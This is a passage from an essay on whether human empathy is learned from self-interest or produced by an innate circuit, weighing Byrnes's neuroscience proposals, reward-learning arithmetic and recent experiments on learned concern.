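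Proof that people are sometimes altruistic would not show that they were born that way. Batson's experiments on adults can therefore count against La Rochefoucauld's view that apparent altruism is disguised self-interest, but not against Gay's view that people learn altruism from self-interest.

### How much people depend on one another

No human infant can survive alone, and children rely on others for food for many years. But this dependence isn't enough to teach a child to value her mother's happiness. Her mother's happiness also has to affect what the child gets.

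Suppose a mother makes dinner on 95 per cent of the days when she is happy and 90 per cent of the days when she isn't. If her child's reward model has one feature for the mother being there and another for the mother being happy, and dinner is worth 1, the weights settle at 0.90 for presence and 0.05 for happiness. The child values her mother's presence far more than her mother's happiness, because dinner comes almost as often when her mother is unhappy.

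In another household, dinner appears on 90 per cent of the mother's good days but only 40 per cent of her bad ones, and the weight on happiness settles at 0.50. The child of this unreliable mother should therefore become ten times as attached to her mother's happiness as the child of the reliable one.

Children in homes where food depends on their parents' moods may become very alert to those moods, and that alertness is empathetic simulation. But if steady, responsive care turned out to make children more concerned about others, the strict account would have trouble explaining why. The psychologist Narvaez (2015) argues that humans are born with certain propensities and capacities, which early care shapes significantly. She describes today's egoism as arrested development. If the care that supports moral development is also dependable, children's concern can't come mainly from their food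 varying with their parents' moods.

A defender could answer that a parent's health matters more than her mood. A mother with a fever can't gather food or carry a toddler, and in a small band without shops or hospitals, nobody may be able to take over all her work. A child there would have better reasons to want her mother well than a child whose food is secure. A happy mother may also hold her child and smile more. If touch and smiles are rewards in themselves, the child benefits from her mother's good mood every day, even when food is secure. However, an argument that relies on these built-in rewards is the minimal-drive account.

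Among adults, food sharing makes people's fortunes depend on each other. Hunters often come home with nothing, and many hunter-gatherer groups share large game beyond the hunter's household. Suppose each hunter in a camp succeeds on one day in four, independently of the others, and everyone eats if anyone succeeds. A hunter who lives alone eats on 25 per cent of days. The table gives the figures for larger camps and for the same camps when one hunter is too ill to go out.

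| Hunters in the camp | Days with food, all healthy | Days with food, one ill | Cost of the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 19 points |
| 5 | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 2 points |

Each hunter gains a great deal from belonging to a bigger camp, but he also loses less when any one companion falls ill. With nine others to rely on, he has little selfish reason to worry about one of them. So people don't always learn more concern for individuals in a more social environment. They should be most likely to learn empathy from self-interest where they rely heavily on a few others and can't replace them.

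The model leaves out several features of real camps that would raise the value of a particular person's health. Hunters vary in skill, and a companion may be the only person who knows how to set a bone or find water in a drought. Friends are also hard to replace.

### Free-riding

The reader objects that freeloading might evolve and make the proposed arrangement unstable, but treats this as secondary. In one sense that is right, because a child can learn from a generous community even if it won't still be generous in a thousand years. But the proposal depends on communities where kindness usually benefits the person who is kind, and freeloaders make those communities rarer.

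Suppose that a nurse in the hunting camp gives up one meal to care for a sick hunter, and that her care gets him back to work a month sooner. In a camp of two, she gains between five and six meals over the month, so nursing him is in her interest. In a camp of ten, she gains only about half a meal, which is less than she gives up. The camp as a whole still gains more than five meals, but most of them go to other people, who are each tempted to leave the nursing to someone else.

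The group can change this by refusing to share with people who don't help. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge writes that nobody wants "an obviously selfish freerider" as an ally. If the nurse would lose her place at the fire by refusing, she is better off giving up one meal. But exclusion only works on freeloaders whom others can identify, so a learner who has seen someone excluded again learns, for selfish reasons, to be seen helping.

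Another commenter under *Against empathy-by-default* thinks group size is decisive. In a close community, people can keep track of who makes an effort and who exploits them. On social media they can't, and strangers can collect sympathy and money by exaggerating their misfortunes. The commenter concludes that empathy becomes harmful beyond the community. That goes too far, since plenty of people in need are strangers, but the point about keeping track applies to learned concern, because a person can't learn whom to value without knowing who has helped her.

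Learned concern has a built-in defence against freeloaders. If the child's brother stops sharing, the value she places on his meals drops by about half after ten alternations, and she becomes less willing to give up food for him. An inborn concern for brothers that didn't adjust in this way would let him exploit her for as long as he liked. For the same reason, though, her learned concern is weakest when he can no longer give her anything, for example because he is badly injured, and that is often when people feel most concern.

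Barnett suspects that people come to hold some rules as moral principles because this makes their commitments credible. You would sooner leave your belongings with someone who thinks theft is wrong than with someone who merely thinks it is against their interests. Sincere people could therefore gain rewards that a shrewd freeloader misses, as long as others can recognise their sincerity. But Barnett describes this as perhaps an evolutionary explanation. If evolution has given people a special tendency to turn cooperative rules into sincere commitments, they didn't learn that tendency from self-interest alone.

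### Parents and teenagers

If people learn concern from what others do for them, it should be strongest in whoever depends most on the other person, which in a family is usually the child. Byrnes says the reverse is often true of teenagers, who are notorious for not being moved by their parents' wellbeing even while they still rely on it. The reader replied that this depends on which kind of wellbeing is at stake and whether the teenager can predict it, and that other priorities may get in the way at that age. This reply is fair, since a fifteen-year-old may reasonably expect dinner whether or not he has hurt his father's feelings, so he too would give little weight to a reliable parent's happiness.

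Parents' care for their children is harder to explain by self-interest. Parents may hope for support in old age, but that benefit is decades away, and Byrnes argues that they like their children far more than any expected return would explain. A newborn provides no food or protection, and her parents lose a lot of sleep.

On the strict account, parents might come to value their baby's wellbeing because it predicts their own rest, since a baby who is fed and comfortable cries less. But they would mainly learn to value the quiet, which they could also get by moving the cot to the far end of the house. They would have no reason to get out of bed when a baby who usually cries at three in the morning stays quiet, yet many parents do get up to check that she is still breathing.

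## The case that caring about others' feelings is an innate drive

A friend's tears can still matter to someone after decades in which they have never done her any harm. Byrnes thinks something must keep making the tears unpleasant, and he proposes an inborn circuit that responds to what another person seems to feel. He describes how this circuit could work in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (third version, May 2026), a preprint that began as a forum post in 2024.

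### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out random and, through experience, acquires everything a person knows. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which include the innate drives. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus seems to respond to undernourishment by causing hunger, making food rewarding, and reducing growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain.

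Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents this division favourably. Its author had already proposed that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, each teaching part of the cortex something the animal needs to learn. That proposal allows for an inborn signal for compassion but doesn't show that one exists.

A hunger circuit can monitor the body directly, but no organ detects that a friend is sad, and genes can't pick out a concept that the child hasn't learned yet. Byrnes compares learned knowledge to a vast table of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Genes may determine roughly which areas handle sounds and which handle sights, but an entry's location reveals little about its meaning. For example, you may react very differently to hearing that Xiu thinks you're cute and hearing that Fang does, although both involve the same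 kinds of data.

A learning algorithm can't make the connection on its own either, because it needs a signal indicating when its answer is right. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* calls this the symbol grounding problem.

Goslings may solve a simpler version of this problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, nearly always its mother, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that an inborn detector responds to something mother-like and trains a predictor on whatever the gosling is looking at. After those few hours, the predictor stops learning for good. Because genes fix where its output goes, inborn circuits can use that output even though the mother's appearance has to be learned. The detector is crude, so a gosling without a mother may follow a boot.

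### How an inborn circuit could read a friend's mood

Byrnes's solution for feelings also starts with crude detectors. He thinks the human brainstem responds to faces, voices and ways of walking, much as it responds to scuttling spiders. Nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently, for instance when mating, fighting and parenting, so they must have some way to recognise them. In his account, these detectors trigger a social attention reflex, a brief, involuntary shift of attention towards the other person.

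Predictors then learn which patterns in the cortex accompany an inborn reaction. After a few encounters with spiders, hearing that one is behind you is enough to alarm you. Similarly, thinking about an absent friend can trigger the social attention reflex.

The third step uses attention to control what a predictor learns. You can picture a dress while looking at a swamp because your visual imagination has temporarily disconnected from your eyes. Byrnes thinks concepts of feelings can disconnect from the body in the same way. While a child is paying attention to her own body, her concept of pain is active only if she is in pain. When her attention is elsewhere, the concept can respond to something else, such as a character in a story.

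Byrnes therefore proposes a predictor that learns only while a person is attending to her own body. It learns to associate her concept of pain with her brainstem's pain signal, and does the same for pleasure and other feelings. He calls it an interoceptive concept finder (interoception is the sense of the body's own condition). When she reads about a furious hero, her concept of rage becomes active although she is at most slightly angry. Learning from this would teach the predictor that the concept doesn't indicate rage, so its learning rate drops to zero, but it still produces an output.

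Finally, the child sees her friend crying. The social attention reflex shifts her attention from her own body to her friend. Her concept of sadness becomes active because it fits her friend's state. The predictor has learned about sadness only from her own sadness, but it now sends a weak sadness signal. A gate in the steering subsystem lets this signal through only during the reflex, so the circuits past the gate can treat the signal as information about someone else.

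Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, although he says even that term may overstate it. It lasts a fraction of a second and only requires the child to associate her friend with sadness, not to imagine being her friend.

Some arithmetic shows why the learning rate matters. Suppose the predictor outputs 1 when the child's concept of pain is fully active, and her friend's pain activates it at half strength. The output is then 0.5, but the child isn't in pain, so the error is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a correction proportional to the concept's activity, each such occasion would weaken the link by 2.5 per cent. Fifty in a row would reduce the output from 0.5 to 0.14, whereas with learning off it would stay at 0.5.

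Byrnes's design avoids the problem with hiding from the reward model whose experience it is evaluating, because it withholds that information only from a specialised predictor. The social attention reflex separately indicates that the feeling belongs to someone else, and the reward model can still tell one person's dinner from another's. *Spatial attention as a “tell” for empathetic simulation?*, an earlier post by Byrnes, looked for the sign that a feeling is someone else's in where attention is directed in space, but he now calls that post wrong.

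The circuit can respond directly only to feelings. A child's brainstem has inborn signals for pain, pleasure and arousal but none for saxophones, so it can't respond directly when she works out that her friend is looking at one.

A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggested that people might have inborn responses to facial expressions, including brief ones they don't consciously notice. Byrnes replies that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He also doubts that brief expressions could trigger inborn reactions many times a day without people learning to notice them, as they notice sudden noises. The point about blindness is a good argument against faces as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out inborn responses to voices, since blind people can hear laughter and crying.

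### The compassion and spite circuit

Sensing a friend's sadness isn't yet a motive to relieve it. Byrnes therefore proposes a compassion and spite circuit that converts the readout into reward or punishment. In simplified form,

r = a × f × p

Here p is positive if the other person seems pleased and negative if they seem to be suffering. The setting f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The multiplier a is the momentary jump in physiological arousal when one recognises the person, which is larger when more seems to be at stake.

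Suppose a child's friend is crying, with p = −0.6, f = 0.5 and a = 1. The child receives a punishment of 0.3. If the person crying is an enemy with f = −0.5, the child receives a reward of 0.3 instead. Byrnes could therefore enjoy Alice's burned fingers if she had become his enemy by stealing his kettle, even if he never expected to see her again.

Arousal explains why people can react differently to two people they like equally. Byrnes feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss, but his boss's moods affect him more because more depends on them. He doesn't think arousal acts only as a multiplier, since very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

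The circuit also responds differently depending on whether the other person is thinking about the observer. *Social drives 1* names each of the four resulting kinds of reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

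Approval Reward requires no additional mechanism. Someone who makes eye contact or says "hey" strongly triggers the social attention reflex in the person addressed, and is usually thinking about that person at the time. A person who is often rewarded at such moments will learn to want others to feel good about her. Byrnes uses this to explain much of status-seeking and norm-following.

Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the desire for admiration vary fairly independently from person to person, which might seem surprising if one circuit produces both. As an example, he imagines Phoebe, who barely reacts to people at the edge of her vision but does react to eye contact. Her circuit fires mostly when others are thinking about her, so she learns to want admiration more than she wants other people to be happy.

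This is plausible, but it means the theory is compatible with either a strong or a weak correlation between the two traits. Byrnes predicts more specifically that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to have a stronger drive for status relative to their compassion. He hasn't checked this, and he doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

### The spider you can't see

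Spillover fades because another person's pain doesn't hurt the learner. To explain why compassion should last longer, *Social drives 1* uses the example of a large spider. An inborn detector can trigger a penalty when someone sees one, but it can't detect a hidden spider nearby, which may be just as dangerous. The two cases are linked only by their similar meanings, and the brain could use this similarity either before or after it produces the reward signal.

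Suppose the brain generalises only afterwards. Seeing the spider brings a reward of −1, and the reward model gives a hidden spider a value of −0.5 because the two situations are similar. But a hidden spider doesn't activate the detector, so the actual reward is 0 and the prediction error is +0.5. After enough errors like this, the hidden spider seems harmless, and closing your eyes seems a good way to deal with the visible one.

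Now suppose the brain also generalises beforehand. A predictor has linked the concept of a spider to the inborn alarm, so believing that one is nearby sets off the alarm and produces a real punishment, say a reward of −0.5. If the reward model also predicts −0.5, it has no error to correct, and the person stays wary of hidden spiders.

Compassion works the same way in Byrnes's account. If the circuit delivers a punishment of 0.3 whenever the child notices her friend crying, the value of the crying settles at −0.3, even if spillover had first set it at −0.5. Comforting her friend also no longer weakens her motive, because the circuit punishes her again the next time she notices her friend crying.

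But generalising before the reward signal doesn't guarantee that the learned association will last, since predictors can also unlearn things. Another reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* objected that if a spider landed on an old exercise bike while he was exploring a basement, the theory would make him afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that the brain would learn a weak association with exercise bikes, but presumes that uneventful encounters with other bikes would then erase or override it.

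A predictor that learned from other people's pain could lose the link in the same way. In Byrnes's account, the predictor learns only from the child's own feelings, which keep reinforcing the link between her concept of pain and real pain. His explanation of lasting compassion therefore depends heavily on the brain switching learning off at the right times.

### Sympathy Reward and looking away

Sympathy Reward is the pleasure people feel when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and the displeasure they feel when that person seems to suffer. They can feel it even when that person isn't present. The obvious result is that a child comes to want her friend's happiness for its own sake and tries to help.

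But Sympathy Reward also gives her a reason to avoid thinking about her friend's sadness. If noticing it is unpleasant, thinking about something else brings relief too. Byrnes cites people who burn out and quit jobs working with traumatised people. He would also find it quite normal for someone to say they stopped seeing Ahmed because he was always miserable and it was getting them down.

People can avoid the displeasure in other ways, which correspond to different parts of the circuit. Seeing the sufferer as less than a person may prevent the social attention reflex. Seeing him as an enemy reverses the sign of f, seeing him as unimportant lowers a, and persuading yourself that he is fine changes p. Byrnes thinks people do all of these. His theory therefore predicts that compassion will sometimes lead people to dehumanise those whose suffering they can't bear to watch.

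But any account in which another person's distress is unpleasant, including Millidge's, also predicts that people will look away. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they like to think of themselves as compassionate because others admire compassion, that anxiety pulls their attention back, and that love and a general interest in people also play a part. So the circuit may need several other drives to produce reliable help.

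Approval Reward also explains why people often feel better after helping than they did before they noticed the problem. Sympathy Reward would only return them to their earlier mood.

A reader asked why people don't just convince themselves that their friends are happy. Byrnes answered that evidence limits what people can believe. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston generally can't believe he is scuba-diving off Madagascar, though people do sometimes talk themselves into convenient beliefs about their friends. Byrnes also thinks that wishing to believe a friend is happy doesn't activate the circuit the way believing it does. He declined to explain why because he didn't want to discuss the details of the brain's algorithms publicly, so readers can't assess that part of his answer.

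The circuit should also make characteristic mistakes. Byrnes's example is concern for the suffering of teddy bears. Sympathy Reward also provides some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, because it responds to how they seem to feel, regardless of what they want. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually outweighs it in such cases.

### Admired friends and wounded enemies

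Friends and enemies don't always provoke the feelings the circuit should produce. It should make a friend's happiness pleasant, but a commenter on *Social drives 1* points out that a friend's award can cause envy. The commenter cites 1988 research by Tesser and colleagues, which found that being outperformed at something important to us is more threatening when the other person is close to us.

Byrnes once thought envy was a social instinct but now regards it as a kind of craving. If Sally has a juice box and I can't have one, watching her drink makes me think of drinking juice myself, which is frustrating. I would feel the same frustration during a juice shortage if I looked at the lunch I usually have with juice. Because watching her feels bad, Sally may start to seem like an enemy, which would explain why someone can feel a stab of envy towards a friend.

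The commenter also cites a survey in Afghanistan in which 65 per cent of respondents said they would save the life of a surrendering enemy combatant who had killed someone close to them, and 31 per cent said they would not. On Byrnes's account, an enemy's suffering should please them. But Byrnes suggests that people can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two, depending on which of that person's qualities they are thinking about. The survey is weak evidence against his account in any case, because respondents may have been following a rule about prisoners or giving the answer they thought honourable.

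Still, if the friend-or-enemy setting can change this quickly, almost any reaction to another person fits the theory. The commenter complained that Byrnes seemed to be "adding more gears", and proposed measuring people's cheek and brow muscles while prompting them to admire and then condemn the same person. Byrnes doubts such experiments are worth doing, because researchers can't tell what a participant is thinking and because he could easily explain either result.

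Byrnes gives a similar answer about stage fright. If frightened speakers looked at the audience's eyes more often, he could say that eye contact frightens them, and if they looked less often, he could say that they were avoiding it. He is candid about the limits of behavioural evidence, but those limits also mean that everyday behaviour can't do much to confirm his theory.

### How sure Byrnes is

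Byrnes is less confident in the later parts of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He considers the two-part brain, the inborn detectors, and the predictors solid. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and learning and the readout of other people's feelings, but these ideas are newer. He calls the compassion and spite circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best".

He hasn't located the neurons that make up the circuit. He guesses that the social attention reflex and the friend-or-enemy setting are somewhere in the hypothalamus. For the interoceptive concept finder, he lists several candidate regions in the cortex and one below it, but says he really doesn't know. He is more definite about arousal, which he attributes to the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 30,000 neurons whose activity can rise and fall within half a second. To find the social attention reflex,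 he suggests identifying the brainstem's face detector, tracing where its signals go, and studying each destination.

The other evidence for an inborn drive is less direct. In *Innateness in Mind*, the philosopher Carruthers uses "innate" to mean "unlearned", and notes that innate traits can still change. For example, people are born disliking bitter tastes but can come to enjoy them. To argue that a trait is innate, he looks for signs that it would have helped our ancestors, is universal, and appears in infancy despite little opportunity to learn it.

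Byrnes gives similar reasons in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* for thinking that the desire for admiration is inborn. Admired people get more help, children crave respect from a very young age, and he thinks people in all cultures want to be admired. Adults want admiration even when it doesn't benefit them. Byrnes would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him.

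These reasons are about admiration, so they support an inborn circuit for compassion only if the same circuit produces both. Universality and early appearance are also weak evidence against the strict learned account. Every human infant depends on other people, so concern learned from that dependence could be universal and begin early.

Byrnes himself offers a simpler explanation for why rats help one another. Perhaps a happy rat makes a particular squeak, and hearing it is a primary reward for other rats. A helpful rat would then not need a circuit for reading feelings. This explanation belongs to the minimal-drive account, and it predicts that rats will lose interest in a companion's happiness if they never hear the squeak.

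Byrnes's spider argument strengthens the minimal-drive account. If a predictor can extend an inborn alarm from visible spiders to hidden ones, another predictor could extend an inborn reward for squeaks or smiles to the belief that an absent companion is happy. A person might then care about a friend in another city without a circuit dedicated to reading feelings. Concern for a friend who is smiling but miserable would still be harder to explain.

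### How benefits decide who counts as a friend

The friend-or-enemy setting determines whether another person's pain is unpleasant or enjoyable, so the theory needs an explanation of how the brain sets it. Byrnes attributes most of this to other social instincts that he hasn't worked out, but he suggests that the setting moves towards "friend" if thinking about someone tends to coincide with feeling good. The good feeling can have a selfish cause, such as getting food from that person when hungry.

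Self-interested learning can therefore direct an innate concern. On the reader's proposal about very social environments, a girl whose brother shares his food learns to value his wellbeing about as much as she benefits from it. In Byrnes's account, the food helps her see her brother as a friend, and the circuit then punishes her when he is sad. How much this hurts depends on how sad he seems and on the settings for friendship and arousal, so her concern can exceed the benefit she has received. This could explain sacrifices too large for the learning rule to account for.

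Self-interest also affects arousal. Byrnes thinks we respond to some people with more arousal for innate reasons, such as their height, and to others because we have learned that they can greatly affect our lives. So the girl may react strongly to her brother's feelings both because he has been good to her and because much of what happens to her depends on him.

People also learn to value compassion in others. Someone who wants to relieve your suffering is useful to know, so evidence that she would help makes her seem more like a friend. Byrnes uses this to explain why observers may condemn someone who deals calmly with a suffering person and then leaves, even if she helped him a little.

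Byrnes's theory and the reader's proposal both predict that children will care most about people who have been good to them, so we couldn't use this pattern to decide between them. Their predictions differ more when a helpful brother is badly injured and has nothing left to share. In Byrnes's account, the brother's pain keeps producing a real punishment for his sister as long as she regards him as a friend. Byrnes doesn't say how long that would be, and admits he is "a bit hazy" about how the setting changes.

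## Whether concern learned from benefit outlasts the benefit

Suppose a girl values her brother's meals at 0.3 because he shares his food often enough to make them worth that much to her. Then he falls ill and needs all of it himself, so his meals now bring her nothing. If the 0.3 then falls to zero, self-interested learning can explain why people care about those who are useful to them, but not why they nurse a sick brother. The strict learned account therefore needs a reason why the value would survive, or a reason to think the benefits seldom end.

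### Byrnes's three cases

In the comments under *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes distinguishes three cases in which people are kind. In case A, a person is kind because it brings her benefits such as tastier food or less pain, and Byrnes expects her to stop when it no longer does. In case B, an innate drive makes another person's happiness, or something close to it, rewarding in itself, so her kindness doesn't depend on what she gets back. In case C, she learns to be kind because it benefits her, over-generalises the habit, and stays kind even where it brings her nothing.

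Byrnes doesn't believe in case C. He says it "proves too much", because an adult who over-generalised like this would also give his childhood address as his own, wear a winter coat in the tropics, and eat a toy train if someone put it on his plate at lunchtime. Adults notice that their situation has changed and adjust.

He points out that driving a car was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, yet he started as soon as he was old enough, "without a second thought". He also dropped his childhood bedtime, hobbies, religious practices and political beliefs. As a child he had some selfish reason to want his parents healthy and happy, but that reason ended when he could support himself. He asks why he would have kept caring about them when he unlearned so much else. He finds it just as implausible that kindness to parents would spread to everyone, since he never started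 calling strangers "mom and dad".

Unlearning may be harder than these examples make it look. A child who can't drive yet knows that adults do, so she learns that driving is forbidden at her age, not that it is bad. But nobody tells her that her mother's happiness will stop mattering when she turns eighteen. The mistakes with the coat and the toy train also become obvious at once, because the traveller gets hot and the train is inedible. Someone who still cares about her father after she leaves home only fails to get a benefit, and she may not notice.

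But Byrnes's argument allows for slow correction. It requires only enough occasions for the learning to happen, and adult life provides many.

### Whether childhood lessons get stuck

Byrnes describes the more general disagreement in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards). On the view he favours, people keep learning all their lives. A child settles into whatever ways of thinking and acting her inborn rewards reinforce around her parents, and into others around her friends. She does the same later in adult society. On the alternative view, she learns her ways early and keeps them for life.

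He accepts that some things persist, such as regional accents and sometimes childhood phobias. But he points out that many Americans changed their minds about gay marriage as adults, and that people can have quite different personalities with family and with friends. He also relies on twin and adoption research. He compares adult life to shaking a jar, because people move house, change jobs and fall in love, and each change leads them to try other ways of living.

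Being selfish is one of the easiest things to try. In *Heritability*, a later post, Byrnes estimates that people have about 200,000 hours of experience by the time they reach adulthood. By then they will certainly have tried being dishonest or antisocial, and will have continued if they found it appealing. Some childhood habits last because the alternative never occurs to people. For example, someone raised religious can stay religious until they move to the city and get atheist roommates. But Byrnes thinks nobody is kind just because being unkind has never occurred to them.

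Acting selfishly for a while wouldn't tell a person where her concern for others came from. Suppose a student stops answering her mother's calls to see how it feels. She will probably feel bad, and in the first week she would feel much the same whether an inborn circuit produces the feeling or she learned it from years of being looked after. Over time, a learned feeling should fade as she ignores more calls, while an inborn one will return each time she thinks of her mother waiting by the phone.

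A commenter on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* also doubts that people explore as thoroughly as Byrnes assumes. There are so many possible ways to live that someone might need more than a lifetime to get from one to a very different one, even if nothing blocks the way. The commenter thinks early experience may fix a person's sense of identity as well as her language. A woman who thinks of herself as a loving daughter might try ignoring a few calls but never seriously try being a daughter who doesn't care.

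Byrnes himself gives examples of lasting defaults. He cites research by Hatemi and McDermott in which siblings' shared childhood environment strongly affected which political party they identified with as adults, but not how liberal or conservative they were. People seem to keep the party label they grew up with even as their views change. Likewise, a son might keep phoning his parents every Sunday because his family does, while how much he cares about what they say depends on something else.

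### Stored values and recomputed values

How quickly the girl stops valuing her brother's meals depends partly on how her brain arrives at the value. It could store a value based on how things have turned out and adjust it a little after each prediction error. Or it could recompute the value whenever she needs it, using what she knows about causes and effects. Researchers call the first method model-free and the second model-based. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that a model-free system saves computation by looking values up but can't adjust to a change until it has experienced the consequences, while a model-based system needs more computation but can adjust right away.

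Suppose the brother announces that he will need all his food from now on. If the girl recomputes, she works out that his meals no longer lead to food for her, and their value drops from 0.3 to 0 before he has eaten another bite. If she relies on a stored value, the announcement changes nothing. She has to watch him eat and get nothing, and each time the value shrinks by a fraction α, the learning rate. After n unrewarded meals it is

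0.3 × (1 − α)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 0.2, about 0.03 remains after ten meals. (This leaves out her own meals, which would slow the decline somewhat by keeping up the value of eating in general.)

| | Straight after the announcement | After 5 meals | After 10 meals | After 20 meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored, α = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | less than 0.01 |
| Stored, α = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
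| Stored, α = 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the formula, the stored value fades with the number of occasions rather than the number of days. If the brother moves abroad and the girl hears twice a year that he is eating well, ten occasions take five years. So a stored value could last a long time for people she rarely has news of, and would fade fastest for the people she lives with.

Even a girl who recomputes may not react at once if nobody tells her that her brother has stopped sharing his food. He used to keep it to himself 40 per cent of the time, so three unshared meals in a row would happen by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Five in a row would happen about 1 per cent of the time, so by then she should suspect that he has changed.

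Experiments on rats suggest that brains use both methods and rely more on stored values with practice. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) describes a procedure in which rats learn to press a lever for sweetened water. Researchers then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea, until the rats no longer want the water. Rats with little training stop pressing the lever, while those with a lot of training keep pressing it.

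This shows that long practice can preserve behaviour after the reward has lost its appeal, but it supports the strict account less than it first seems to. The well-trained rats are working for water they don't want. The human equivalent is someone who fetches a toy whenever he hears crying and doesn't care whether it cheers anyone up. *Motivational control of habits* quotes a definition of habitual actions as ones "simply triggered by the appropriate stimulus". Such an action has no goal, so it can't be aimed at another person's welfare, as prosocial concern must be.

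For concern to last, the girl has to value an outcome, such as the brother being fed, and be able to plan for it. She might cook for him one day and borrow from a neighbour the next. Planning would lower the value only if she went on to ask what his being fed will do for her. If she always asked that, she would abandon him as soon as he made his announcement. Otherwise, she would go on helping until experience had lowered the value.

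Byrnes's own theory suggests that people often act on a thought because it appeals to them, without considering whether it will bring later rewards. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says that to know whether Carol will take cocaine, one should ask whether the thought of taking it appeals to her when it comes to mind. If he is right, learned concern shouldn't vanish as soon as the benefit ends. A child who has come to like her brother's happiness should lose her concern gradually, unlike a friend who was calculating all along and turns on people as soon as the situation changes.

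Gęsiarz and Crockett describe a third, Pavlovian system. It produces inborn reactions, such as approaching food, and extends them to anything that has come to signal food. These reactions can be very persistent. In one procedure, animals first learn that a signal means food. The researchers then deliver the food only if the animals stay away from the signal, but the animals keep approaching it for thousands of trials and get nothing.

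In the same way, a child might be drawn to a brother who used to feed her, and an inborn tendency to approach signals of food isn't a social drive. But Pavlovian reactions depend on current needs. Rats normally avoid a lever that they associate with very salty water, but after an injection that mimics a lack of salt, they sniff and nibble at it. If the child's attraction to her brother worked this way, it should be strongest when she was hungry. It also wouldn't necessarily make her care how he was.

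### Liking that outlasts the reward

A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Psychologists call this extinction, and the formula for stored values predicts it. If concern works the same way, it will probably fade once the benefits end.

Liking seems to be more durable. In research on evaluative conditioning, experimenters pair something neutral, such as an unfamiliar picture, with something people already like or dislike, and people's feelings about the picture shift in the same direction. According to *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, many studies find that showing the picture by itself afterward changes people's liking for it only slightly or not at all.

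This is probably the best evidence that concern could outlast its benefits. The girl may stop expecting anything when her brother sits down to eat and still like seeing him enjoy his food. Her liking would then reflect past associations, as in John Gay's account of benevolence, rather than an expectation of what she will get. The prediction-error rule would not describe it, and its value might stay close to 0.3.

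The same finding weakens Byrnes's argument against spillover, because he assumes that a liking that brings no reward will correct itself. But it doesn't refute him, since people clearly do learn to feel differently about similar things, as when someone likes tofu and dislikes feta.

A participant also gives up nothing by continuing to like a picture, while the girl has to give up food and sleep to nurse her brother. Her situation is closer to counterconditioning, in which experimenters pair the liked thing with something unpleasant instead of showing it alone. Each bad night may lead her to associate her brother with exhaustion. The strict account requires evidence that learned liking survives such pairings for years.

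### Learning to care about a cartoon character

Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel, psychologists at the University of Southern California, tested an idea very close to the reader's proposal about social environments. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025) reports their four online experiments, with 1,500 American adults in total, on whether people can learn to associate a reward with what another person feels, as opposed to a visible cue such as a smile.

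Participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday ups and downs, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike, according to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, the university's account of the research. After each scene, a number on the screen showed what the participant had gained or lost. For some participants the pairing was congruent, so they gained when the character was happy and lost when it was unhappy. For others it was incongruent, with the gains and losses reversed.

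The researchers then showed participants new scenes with the same character, without any gains or losses. Participants with congruent training reported stronger empathic feelings. They also worked harder to earn rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions, which suggests that the training affected more than what they reported.

In the last experiment, participants chose digital gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. Sometimes choosing the card it liked meant losing points. Those who had learned to associate the character's happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or took longer to decide against it. Wachtel calls the effect "subtle but meaningful".

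Because the scenes were new, the participants can't have learned to value those particular events. They had learned to value something more general, probably the character's happiness. In the gift card choice, a participant who recomputed the value of each option from its effect on her own score would never pick the card that left her with fewer points. If the training makes her lean towards that card, the character's happiness has a stored value that her knowledge of the loss doesn't cancel. This is a small, artificial instance of the change that Byrnes's case C requires, in which someone who learned a preference because it benefited her acts on it even when it leaves her worse off.

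Wachtel also reports that the connection "remains strong even after the rewards stop", but mentions no delay between the training and the tests. A value that fades slowly would also look strong at first. Five unrewarded scenes would leave 59 per cent of it at a learning rate of 0.1, and 90 per cent at a rate of 0.02. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers would need to test people after many unrewarded scenes, and again weeks later.

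Some of the difference between the groups may come from resentment. The incongruent group lost when the character was happy, so they may have learned to resent its good moods. Congruent training could have raised empathy, incongruent training could have lowered it, or both. A group whose gains were unrelated to the character's mood would help distinguish these possibilities.

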